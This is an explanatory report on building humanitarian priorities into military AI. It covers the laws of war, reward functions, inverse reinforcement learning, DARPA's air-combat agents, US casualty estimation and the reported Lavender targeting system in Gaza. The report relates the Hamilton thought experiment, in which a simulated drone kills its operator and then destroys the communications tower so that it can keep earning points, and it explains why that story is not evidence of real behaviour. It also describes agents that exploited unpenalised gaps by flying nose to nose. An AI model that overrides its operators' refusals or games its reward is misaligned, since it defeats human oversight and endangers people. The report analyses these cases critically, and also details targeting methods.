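# Inferring Humanitarian Priorities for Military AI: Collateral Damage, the Laws of War and Learned Objectives

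## The rules of war and how a machine can learn an objective

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Much of it protects civilians, and it leaves many of the decisions on which their safety depends to commanders' judgement. Armed forces now use software that ranks targets, estimates how many civilians an attack would kill and, in some weapons, applies force without a further human command. Developers must give this software an objective. They can write the priority of protecting civilians into that objective as a rule or a number, or have the software infer it from commanders' past decisions. Both approaches require some knowledge of the law on attacks and of the part of machine learning that deals with rewards.

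### The rules on attack

The central text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction. The parties to a conflict "shall at all times distinguish" between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 adds that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". They lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

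Article 52 sets two conditions for an object to count as a military objective. The object must make an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets both conditions at almost any time. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front meets them only while it is used that way. The vehicle example comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and works to have states respect it. If there is doubt about whether a building that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, has a military use, Article 52 presumes that it does not.

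An attack on a lawful target may still kill civilians nearby. Lawyers call this incidental harm, and soldiers call it collateral damage. The rule of proportionality, in Article 51, prohibits an attack whose expected incidental harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty sets no ratio or ceiling for what counts as "excessive", and no common unit for comparing a dead bystander with a destroyed radar.

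Both sides of the comparison are also broader, or at least vaguer, than they first appear. For harm, the ICRC includes indirect or "reverberating" effects, such as those that follow from damage to a city's infrastructure, however distant in time or place, if the attacker could reasonably foresee them. For military advantage, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and several other countries hold that one must assess the attack as a whole, not each strike separately. The ICRC accepts this where strikes form one concerted operation, such as a set of weapons sent against enemy radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system, provided that the "whole" is a finite event with defined limits. Before a program can compare harm with advantage, someone has to choose which strikes to count together, and a broad choice makes nearly any single strike look worthwhile.

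Article 57, on precautions in attack, demands "constant care" to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize incidental harm, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and give warning if circumstances permit. Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that puts civilians in least danger. Queguiner, in an article for the Red Cross's review, credits the delegates to the diplomatic conference of 1974 to 1977 with putting these duties into a written list. How much the duties require depends heavily on the meaning of "feasible". Algeria declared on joining the treaty that it understood the word in view of "the circumstances and the information and means available at the time", in the text reproduced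 by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). A force with better sensors must therefore take more precautions before it fires.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. These absences matter in practice because several of these states are among the most active builders and users of military software.

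Customary law fills most of the gap left when a state has not joined the treaty. It consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding, and it applies to them whether or not they have joined a treaty containing the same rule. The ICRC (1995) set out to establish what those rules are, partly because some conflicts involve states that are not bound by the relevant treaty. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the resulting study, gives the proportionality rule in the treaty's own terms and concludes that state practice has made it customary law in both wars between states and civil wars. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, pairs each of the treaty's main rules on attack, including distinction and precautions, with its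 customary counterpart. An American or Iranian commander therefore owes civilians the same core duties as a German one, though a state outside the treaty has more room to contest the details of its wording.

### The reasonable commander

The law does not define how much harm is excessive, so someone's judgment has to set the limit. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign proposed using the judgment of a "reasonable military commander". In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal's judges set out a similar test, asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

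The test depends on what the commander expects when deciding to attack. A commander might check a building carefully, expect one civilian death in return for destroying an important headquarters, and learn afterwards that a family of eight had come in by the back door as the bomb fell. That attack may well have been lawful. If another commander expects twenty civilian deaths for a trivial gain, the attack is unlawful even if the bomb fails to explode and nobody dies. The reason is practical as much as moral, because a rule based on the outcome could not guide people who have to decide before they know it.

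None of this excuses a commander who chose not to look for information. The ICRC says commanders must be judged on the information reasonably available from all sources, and must do everything feasible to obtain more. They must keep collecting and analysing it until the attack is launched and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The standard therefore covers both what the commander knew and what a careful person in the same post would have found out.

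The legal test depends on what a commander expected from an attack, whereas a casualty record shows what happened. A system trained only on recorded deaths would therefore learn partly from luck. Training it on the legal test would require knowing what the commander could see at the time, what he expected and what he hoped to gain, and armed forces may not have recorded all of that.

"Reasonable" also leaves room for more than one answer. The committee of 2000 doubted that commanders with different doctrines and experience would always agree in close cases, a claim researchers can test empirically. The ICRC argues that the classifications on which distinction depends "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula" because they involve values and context. Bruun and her colleagues heard a similar view from the 27 legal experts who attended their workshop in Stockholm in November 2022.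 One reason participants gave for limiting reliance on machines was that some rules call for judgements that nobody can translate into technical indicators. The ICRC is both an expert and an advocate for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, which is a reason to treat its stricter conclusions with some caution, but many others share its view on this point.

### Reward, policy and constraint

The software on a drone circling over a town might detect what appears to be a rocket launcher beside a row of shops. The drone can strike, wait, or ask a human operator. The *state* is everything the software represents about the situation at that moment, such as the object's position, the probability that it is a launcher, the number of people nearby and the remaining fuel. The *action* is whichever of the three options the drone carries out. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state,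 including states that have never occurred.

A *reward function* gives each situation or action a number, and a learning system tries to maximise the total. In reinforcement learning, the software takes a series of actions, collects the rewards and penalties, and gradually learns a policy that earns as much as possible in the long run, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones (Kasenberg, 2017, *AI Ethics*).

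An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on this function. Suppose the engineers award 10 points for destroying the launcher and subtract *w* points for each civilian death the software predicts.

- Striking at once would kill three civilians, on the software's estimate, so it is worth 10 − 3*w*.
- If the drone waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that the street empties before the launcher drives off. The drone can then strike without harming anyone, which makes waiting worth 6.
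- Asking takes as long as waiting and comes to the same thing, except that the engineers charge one point for the operator's time. It is worth 5.

When *w* is 1, the drone strikes, because striking is worth 7 and waiting is worth 6. When *w* is 2, striking is worth only 4, so the drone waits. The decision changes at *w* = 4/3, although the cameras, the casualty estimate and the learning method stay the same. The drone does not ask the operator at any value of *w*, because the reward function penalizes taking the operator's time and gives no credit for anything the operator might notice.

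A *constraint* is a limit that the system must respect however much reward it would gain by crossing it. For example, the engineers might bar the drone from striking without the operator's consent when the software detects any civilian within fifty metres. An unapproved strike is then unavailable whatever the value of *w*. Rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a force may use its weapons, often take this form and are often more restrictive than the law. A very large penalty can look like a constraint in testing, but the system will still strike if the target is worth enough points to exceed the penalty.

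### Inferring the reward from decisions

Few commanders would be willing to name a value for *w*, and fewer would name the same figure twice. But commanders do make decisions, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from those. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They first described all the reward functions under which a given policy would be optimal, then derived three algorithms for the task. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a learner who watches an expert, and treated the expert's reward as a weighted sum of features that the engineers list in advance. In the drone example, the features are launchers destroyed and expected civilian deaths, and the unknown is *w*, the weight on the deaths.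 Suppose a commander is shown the case and chooses to wait. If she is maximising a reward of this form, *w* must be at least 4/3. Suppose she is then shown the same street with one civilian in it, all else equal, and strikes. Now 10 − *w* must be at least 6, so *w* is at most 4. Each recorded decision is called a *demonstration*, and these two imply that the launcher is worth between 2.5 and 7.5 civilian lives, though every figure in that range fits them equally well.

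This appeals to people who work on military systems because proportionality seems to be the same kind of problem as driving, the example Abbeel and Ng used to motivate their method. A person can drive competently without being able to say exactly how she trades speed against distance from other vehicles. Similarly, the law leaves proportionality to a person's judgement because nobody has managed to write that judgement down, and IRL needs only examples of the person exercising it. Kasenberg gives two reasons for inferring the reward instead of copying the behaviour: the demonstrations will not cover every situation, and the machine may not be able to take the same actions as the human. Both reasons apply in war, where two cases are seldom quite alike.

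He also observes that people do not always do what is right, which is a problem for learning from any archive of past strikes. A more basic reservation is that IRL returns a formula, and the ICRC holds that no formula can wholly capture these judgements. If the ICRC is right, this applies to a formula that an algorithm recovers from a commander's choices as much as to one that a lawyer writes. Defenders of IRL have to reply that an imperfect formula may still come close enough in the cases that matter, and that reply needs evidence.

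### Estimating, weighing and prohibiting

A good deal of confusion about humanitarian AI comes from running together three different tasks.

Estimating harm means predicting what an attack would do: how many people are in the building, how far the fragments fly, whether the hospital down the road loses its electricity. These questions have factual answers, even if they are uncertain and investigators sometimes never establish them. More data and better physics improve the estimate, and one can check it against what actually happened.

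Weighing harm means judging whether the expected deaths are too many for the expected gain, which no measurement can settle. A commander could learn from a flawless casualty model that three civilians will die and still not know whether three is excessive. In the drone example, the estimate is the 3 and the weighing is the *w*. An armed force that advertises more accurate estimates may have done nothing to improve *w*.

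No commander may make civilians the object of an attack, however valuable the result. This part of the law is therefore a constraint, and a reward function that only penalizes deliberate attacks on civilians heavily misstates it, because a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty. Applying the prohibition still requires someone to classify the people and objects in view, and that classification is uncertain. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he steals for profit, but if he steals to help the enemy he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. The two thefts may look identical on camera. A system can therefore avoid attacking anyone it classifies as a civilian and still kill civilians it has mistaken for fighters.

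The duty to take feasible precautions applies throughout, and part of it is more tractable than the rest. Where two targets offer a similar advantage, or two weapons would do the same job, the attacker must choose the one that endangers fewer civilians. That comparison requires estimates of harm but no exchange rate between lives and military gain, so in the drone example any positive *w* gives the same answer. Software could in principle help a great deal here without anyone having solved proportionality. But "feasible" takes military considerations into account, so when the safer option takes longer, costs more or puts the attacker's own troops at greater risk, the attacker must again weigh civilian harm against military considerations.

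### Weapons that select and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Sensors trigger the strike when something matches a stored target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The technology can be crude and need not involve AI. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, as well as the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. It says armed forces typically use such systems against objects like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and nearly always with a human supervisor who can intervene. It also says these limits are loosening.

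A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions that a person formally makes. It may rank suspects, draw a blast radius on a map or propose a weapon. The ICRC's paper does not cover such software, and neither does much of the diplomatic debate about "killer robots", although these systems can influence far more attacks than any weapon that fires itself.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in when the human judgement happens. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. The ICRC concludes that the user must therefore assess, before activation, every strike the weapon could make over the whole area and period, and allow for foreseeable changes between activation and a strike. It thinks this is possible only under tight limits on targets, area and duration. For example, a weapon that looks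 for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may be triggered by similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. If such a weapon carried a learned weight on civilian lives, it would apply that weight after the last human decision. A decision-support system applies the weight earlier, when it produces the list or recommendation for the person who approves the strike, and that person may never see the weight.

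In both arrangements the legal duty stays with people. Bruun and colleagues report that states broadly agree that IHL permits commanders to use autonomous functions to support, inform and even carry out parts of these judgements, within limits. Those limits remain in dispute, and legal argument alone is unlikely to settle them because they depend partly on how well the machines perform. Can engineers write the protection of civilians into such systems as rewards and constraints, or infer it from commanders' decisions, so that it still holds in cases neither group foresaw?

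## Hand-written rewards in air-combat agents

Engineers have hand-written rewards for combat software and, in at least one case, published every term. That software flew simulated F-16s in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2019 and 2020. The simulation contained no civilians, so the trials offer no direct evidence about humanitarian priorities. They show what can happen when people write down a much easier objective, shooting down one other aircraft, and let a learning system maximise it.

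### How the game kept score

Eight teams entered, from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin. Each fight put two F-16s within sight of each other with guns as their only weapon. The simulator did not model bullets. An aircraft scored whenever it held its opponent inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance *d* of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

(3000 − *d*) / 2500

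so a shot from 500 feet did the most harm and one from 3,000 feet did none. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and after five minutes the fight was a draw.

This score is very hard to learn from. An untrained agent steering at random will almost never hold another jet in a two-degree cone, so it earns nothing and has nothing to improve on. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, adding points for intermediate steps that experts believe lead to success. The tournament's organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory were wary of it. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), DeMay, White and colleagues warn that shaping is prone to encourage behaviour the developers did not intend, and that it can keep the agent from finding the best policy because the developers have already specified part of the solution. They relied on a series of gradually harder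 tasks for their own practice opponents, while Lockheed Martin's team chose shaping.

### One team's reward, term by term

Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, finished second. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it as three separately trained policies with a fourth on top that chooses among them ten times a second. The first policy, which they call Control Zone, tries to settle behind the opponent, where the opponent can do nothing to shake it off. Its reward is the sum of six terms:

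- **Position:** points for sitting behind the opponent with the nose on it, and a penalty for letting the opponent do the same.
- **Closure:** points for gaining on the opponent from behind, with a penalty for the reverse.
- **Gun:** points for holding the opponent in the firing cone.
- **Exposure:** a penalty for being in the opponent's firing cone.
- **Altitude:** a penalty of up to 4 that sets in at around 1,300 feet, a little above the height at which the aircraft loses.
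- **Distance:** a penalty of up to 2 for following too closely, meant to stop the aircraft from flying past its target.

The other two policies are "shooters", one aggressive and one conservative. Their rewards include the gun, exposure and altitude terms but not the other three. A simple penalty for pointing the nose away from the opponent replaces the position term.

Replacing the position term with an aiming term changes the tactics. If *t* is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, as a fraction of 180 degrees, then *t* = 0 is perfect aim. Control Zone's position term is very nearly 1 − *t* behind the opponent and very nearly −1 in front, however good the aim. The shooters' aiming term is −*t*^(4/9), which reaches its best value, 0, whenever the agent points straight at its opponent, from any direction. An agent flying nose to nose with the enemy therefore gets the worst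 possible position score under Control Zone and the best possible aiming score under the two shooter policies. Pope and colleagues likewise conclude that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head on, because their aiming term ignores which way the opponent is facing.

The engineers set the numbers by trial and error. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few replays, and the engineers adjusted the terms until the flying looked right. The agent seems to have been weaker when its reward stated the objective more directly. In 300 test fights, a version whose top-level policy was scored only on gun hits given and taken won 91 more fights than it lost. Two later versions, which also had penalties for pointing away and for flying low, had margins of 119 and 126, although they trained from a somewhat different mix of starting positions.

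### The head-on attacks

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the tournament. On 20 August 2020, its agent beat an experienced graduate of the F-16 instructor course, call sign Banger, 5–0. Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, taking aggressive shots from head on and from the side. Heron's reward may have differed considerably from Lockheed's, but its agent used similar tactics. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent turned towards its enemy at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

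Human pilots may not do this in training. The U.S. Air Force (2020) instruction in force that month required aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart in ordinary air-to-air manoeuvring. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Air Force rules also limited the angle from which a pilot could fire the gun, and that the agent gained an advantage because it had to follow neither limit. The separation rule prevents accidents, and it also makes sense in combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

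The agents broke no rule they had been given. The Air Force prohibits flying inside 500 feet, but the game only stops counting damage within that distance and deducts no points for being there. An agent with fast, accurate aim could therefore gain by flying through it.

The 5–0 result is much weaker evidence about real air combat. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, with no sensor noise. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, claimed superiority only "in this limited environment".

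### Adding the missing rules

DARPA next put agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses for research. The agents first flew it in late 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but said the aircraft did not behave quite as the simulations had predicted. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

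Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the team added the rule before flight. A Defense Department update that DefenseScoop (2024) quoted separates safety requirements from "ethical requirements". The safety requirements covered the aircraft's flight limits and collisions with the ground or other aircraft. The ethical requirements covered combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire".

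The team checked compliance by testing. It flew the agents only after simulations showed them to be routinely safe, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The Defense Department described this work as done "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that nobody had mathematically proved that the software would obey the rules in every situation.

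Breaking Defense reported that a DARPA video claimed the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. That is encouraging after the behaviour seen in 2020, but the claim comes from the people who ran the tests. The norm closest to protecting bystanders requires a clear avenue of fire, and none of the norms requires the agent to judge whether a target is lawful or how many people an attack would kill.

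Later work has made the tests more realistic. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot wrote that the X-62A still lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air-to-air combat.

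The first gap has begun to close. In tests in April 2026, an infrared sensor tracked a live T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which flew 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A parallel series tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous aircraft from crossing limits set by the user. The school's statement, in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no figures for how well the rules worked, but the design is significant because such a limit is a constraint that can be separate from the reward used to train the agent.

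DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an ordinary fleet F-16, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The next goal is multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. The outgoing programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in those conditions.

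### Why military objectives resist specification

Some of the difficulty in these tests would arise with any robot, but much of it comes from the military setting and would also affect software that scores people using surveillance data, as well as any reward built from humanitarian law.

Real combat supplies few examples to learn from. The X-62A's agents learned from "billions" of simulated runs, and the team then had 21 flights to find where the simulations were wrong. Pope and colleagues found that even moving PHANG-MAN to a different type of graphics processor sometimes turned a win into a loss, because it changed the outputs by about one part in a million and the differences accumulated at fifty decisions a second. If simulation and reality can diverge because of rounding, they can certainly diverge over how people on the ground behave under fire.

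Simulators also leave out civilians. PHANG-MAN's inputs described only its own aircraft and one opponent. If the engineers had added a penalty of a million points for each civilian death, the penalty would have been zero in every fight and taught the agent nothing. A reward can depend only on what the simulation contains, so the simulation has to include civilians who move and react plausibly before a penalty for their deaths can affect what the agent learns.

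Opponents adapt, so the problem the reward was designed for keeps changing. Banger began by flying according to the rules, studied the agent, and survived longer in each round, although he never hit it. Lockheed's team trained its agent against thirty different opponents as well as earlier copies of itself, and still found that each policy's performance depended on its opponent. This complicates adding restraint, because an enemy who learned that an aircraft always turns away at 500 feet could fly straight at it.

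Orders change too, sometimes between missions. In the 2020 instruction, the minimum separation was 500 feet by day, 1,000 at night or around tankers, and 1,500 in certain exercises with night-vision goggles. Exercise directors also had to issue special instructions for each exercise, and in November 2022 the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) replaced that instruction. PHANG-MAN's lower-level policies took up to a month to train. An order built into their reward would often be out of date before training finished, which is a strong practical reason to keep such limits in separate constraints that people can edit.

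Finally, secrecy keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Anyone can read Lockheed's 2021 reward, notice that the shooters' aiming term ignores which way the opponent is facing, and suspect that these agents will attack head on. Public accounts of the X-62A say only that its agents earned rewards for doing the right thing, and officials would not even tell Defense One (2024) and other reporters who had won the dogfights, because the result was classified. An enemy could exploit a published reward, which is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy would also hide a badly chosen weight on civilian lives from the lawyers and humanitarian organisations most likely to object to it.

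### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. When its operator refused permission for some strikes, it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The story spread around the world as a real test. Hamilton then said he had misspoken. The scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

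The thought experiment illustrates a real feature of reward functions, though it is not evidence of how any system has behaved. If an agent earns points for destroying missile sites and a refusal only stops it from earning them, the agent gains by removing the source of refusals if it can. Penalizing one way of doing this leaves the others open.

The story does not show how likely this is. The agent would need to represent the operator in its state, have an action that could harm him, and discover during training that using it increased its reward. PHANG-MAN met none of these conditions because it controlled the aircraft's control surfaces and throttle in an environment that contained two jets. The scenario also depends on the designers treating the operator's consent as an obstacle to earning points. A working constraint against releasing any weapon without consent would have protected the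 operator, the tower and the missile sites.

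## Suspicion scores and civilian casualty limits in targeting

The simulator contained no civilians, so the rewards for the air-combat agents had no term for them. For more than twenty years, staff who plan real air strikes have estimated how many civilians a bomb will kill and compared the figure with a limit. In Gaza, according to Israeli reporters, intelligence officers also used a score for how likely each person was to be a fighter. Together, the limit and the score can determine which strikes go ahead, so they already act as an objective, although nobody designed them as a reward function.

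### How the US military estimates civilian casualties

The most detailed public account of how the US military estimates collateral damage is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the Pentagon's most senior officers to all US commands. An analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian buildings or gathering places inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next of five levels, where tighter restrictions on the weapon generally shrink the area.

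1. The analyst uses one radius, large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory.
2. The radius narrows to one that covers guided weapons as a class.
3. The analyst chooses a particular warhead and fuse.
4. The bomb must explode underground or inside the target building, which absorbs its fragments, and the analyst considers how the neighbouring buildings are constructed.
5. If civilians remain inside the hazard area, the analyst estimates the number of casualties.

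Some targets, including buildings with both military and civilian uses, are level 5 whatever the radius. The radii depend on a value judgement. For the first three levels, they mark the distance at which someone standing unprotected in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Weapons tests can measure that distance, but somebody had to decide that 10 per cent was acceptable.

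The level 5 formula is simple enough to work out by hand:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The casualty factor is 0.25 for people indoors in the outer half of the radius and 1 for everyone else. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20,000 square feet of an apartment block lie in that outer half, and the command's tables give four people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day. The estimate is then 20 casualties at night and 10 by day. If the limit is 15, the analyst can record the strike as low risk with the restriction "Day attack only". Choosing the hour of attack, which here halves the expected harm, is the tractable part of the law on precautions.

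The estimate depends heavily on the density figures. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census data. If the block held four people per 1,000 square feet by day as well, the daytime strike would also exceed the limit, but the worksheet would not show this.

The method also leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, weapons that malfunction and secondary explosions. On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in West Mosul. According to the Defense Department, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. A casualty limit could hardly have stopped him, because staff can apply a limit only to people they know about.

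The Joint Chiefs acknowledge many of these weaknesses and tell staff never to present the estimate as a precise "casualty count". But under a limit of 15, who must approve the strike depends on whether the estimate is 15 or 16, however rough it is.

Better feedback would help. Another Defense Daily article quotes a 2018 study, co-authored by Larry Lewis of the research group CNA, which found that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data". A Pentagon spokesman replied that civilian casualties have too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of one tool. Lewis disagreed strongly, and he has the better argument. Without isolating a tool's effect on casualties, the military could still check whether strikes predicted to kill five people kill about that many. This check requires investigators on the ground, and Garlasco says the US military stopped sending them in 2015.

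### The casualty cut-off value

The limit in the apartment example is a casualty cut-off value. The defence secretary or the president sets it in the rules of engagement for each operation. If they set none, the regional commander may set one. If the estimate exceeds the value, the regional command must send the target to the defence secretary or the president for approval, unless they have delegated that power.

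Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, gave Defense Daily an account of how preset civilian casualty limits originated. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, a drone crew watched the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walk to his car with four other people. Gersten's colleagues took the four for bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said they could not prove it and stopped the strike. Some months later, the command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six could strike a target with four bystanders without argument from the lawyers. This is one participant's recollection, and Gersten has a low opinion of the resulting limits.

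The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. It also varied by target. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Under the same law of proportionality, an American commander in Iraq in 2003 could have accepted ten expected deaths on his own authority, while one fighting Islamic State would usually have needed permission.

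The cut-off therefore constrains who may decide on a strike and should not be read as a legal test. Even if the limit is 30, ten expected deaths could be excessive when the target is an empty storage shed, and a strike above the limit may be lawful if the target matters enough. The Joint Chiefs state that their method does not change a commander's legal obligations and should not be treated as evidence of customary law. The U.S. Air Force's *Law of War (LoW) Advanced* (2018), a training course, teaches that rules of engagement may never be looser than the law. Some critics have called the cut-off itself a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejects this because of the state of mind the International Criminal Court's statute requires for a conviction.

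The distinction is harder to keep in practice. A Joint Chiefs instruction lists five questions to answer before any attack. The fifth is whether the harm would be excessive and whether someone more senior must approve the attack. The instruction's chapter on casualty estimates repeats this question but includes only the part about approval. If Gersten's account of the conference is right, officers wanted a number so that they could settle proportionality beforehand.

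Approval from above was not always hard to get. Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. Austin told him to do as he saw best "100 times out of 100". A limit that an officer can get approved with one phone call is a weak constraint, though having to make the call may still make the officer think twice.

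The Pentagon dropped civilian casualty limits from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had not found them "effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired general, argues that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and lengthens wars, giving groups like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, says there is strong evidence that civilians fare better when the limit is lower. That is plausible, but a command that sets a low limit is probably careful in other ways too, so it would be difficult to isolate the effect of the limit.

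Some form of threshold seems to have remained after the Pentagon removed the cut-off from its instruction. The Air Force course from October 2018, which cites the revised instruction, still teaches that targets beyond a regional commander's collateral damage thresholds go to the defence secretary or the president.

These calculations begin after someone has decided that the target is military. Mistakes in that decision appear to be the bigger problem. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification."

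### Lavender

On 3 April 2024, six months into Israel's war with Hamas in Gaza, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call published *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation of a system for identifying people to kill. Drawing on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, *Lavender* describes software that used mass surveillance of Gaza's population to rate almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the officers, the software learned the characteristics of known members and then looked for other people who shared them.

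The report also drew on a 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, published under a pseudonym. Abraham identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit. The book describes a similar machine and gives examples of evidence that might raise a person's rating, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses. These examples come from the book, and nobody has published a list of the evidence Lavender used.

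In an interview with Democracy Now!, Abraham said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. According to his sources, as reported by the Israeli news site Ynet, army intelligence staff checked a random sample of the results, concluded that the system was 90 per cent accurate, and approved it for extensive use.

One source quoted in the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) described staff as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds checking each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

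The civilian casualty limits reportedly depended on the target's rank. An officer told the Guardian, in a passage that SiliconANGLE (2024) reproduced, that he had permission to kill 15 to 20 civilians in attacks on low-ranking targets. Abraham reported that the army had on several occasions accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in attacks on senior commanders.

The same officer said of the choice of weapon, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". The American method strongly discourages unguided bombs from level 4 onwards and reserves them for cases where guided ones are unavailable. If the officer's account is right, the cost of a guided bomb was also weighed against the lives of the people it might have spared.

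Other software affected when the attacks took place. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly monitored the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. Waiting for a man to go home to his family tends to mean attacking when more people are in the building, whereas an American analyst using the worksheet above would look for the hour when the fewest were there.

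### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. It said its strikes follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes part of the reply, in which the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups and denied a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. UPI (2024) reported that a few days later a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender to gather and analyse information on alleged Hamas targets.

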